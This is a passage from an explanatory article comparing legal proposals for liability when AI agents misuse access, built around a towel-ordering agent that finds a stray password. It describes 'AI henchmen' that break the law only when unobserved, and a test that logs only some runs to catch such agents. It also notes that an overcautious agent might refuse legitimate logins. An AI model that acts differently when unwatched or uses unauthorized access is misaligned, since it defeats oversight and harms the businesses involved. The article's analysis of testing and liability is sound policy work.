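*Law-Following AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the law should place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. Yao's agent would ask the manager about the password and could go ahead if the manager approved, but a law-following agent would refuse even with approval if it concluded the access was illegal.

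The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the people they serve. It compares them to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Investigators could test whether an agent is a henchman by running the towel order many times with a stray password in the mailbox, with the towel maker recording who logs in for only some of the runs. An agent that used the password only when nobody would notice would be a henchman.

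A court could ask whether the agent's design was good enough without deciding whether the agent has a mind. To obey a rule against unauthorized access, an agent only has to recognize that access is probably unauthorized and stop. The log suggests that the towel agent could recognize this. But *Law-Following AI* would sometimes let agents take actions that may be illegal, so people could disagree about how likely it must be that access is unauthorized before an agent has to stop. A very cautious agent would also refuse to use logins that the towel maker had meant its customers to have.

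The agent has no money to pay the towel maker, so giving it a duty doesn't replace the liability of the companies behind it. *Law-Following AI* treats that liability as a complement to the agent's duty and suggests penalties for people who develop or use henchmen. It also proposes that some agents have to pass a test before they are deployed. The case for this is strongest in government, where legal immunities often block lawsuits. The article leaves open whether other uses justify such requirements, and buying towels would be one of the weaker cases.

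### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Evidence it needs | Who would be liable to the towel maker | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hilbert: trace human choices | Decisions from training to supervision | Everyone at fault, in proportion | A choice isn't necessarily a fault |
| Ayres and Balkin: objective care | What a careful company would have done | Hotel group, developer or both | Unsuitable for crimes that require intent |
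| Gervais and Nay: five factors | The agent's behavior and setting | Mainly the hotel group, perhaps also the developer | No threshold for intent |
| Mukherjee and Chang: Operational Agency | Goals, test reports, logs and safeguards | Mainly the developer, if its records show fault | The developer holds much of the evidence |
| Yao: Reasonable Agent Standard | Permissions, approvals and logs | Mainly the developer, or whoever removed the limits | Users may approve without reading |
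| *Law-Following AI*: duties for agents | Tests of whether the agent refuses illegal acts | The companies, since the agent can't pay | Unclear how much legal risk an agent may take |
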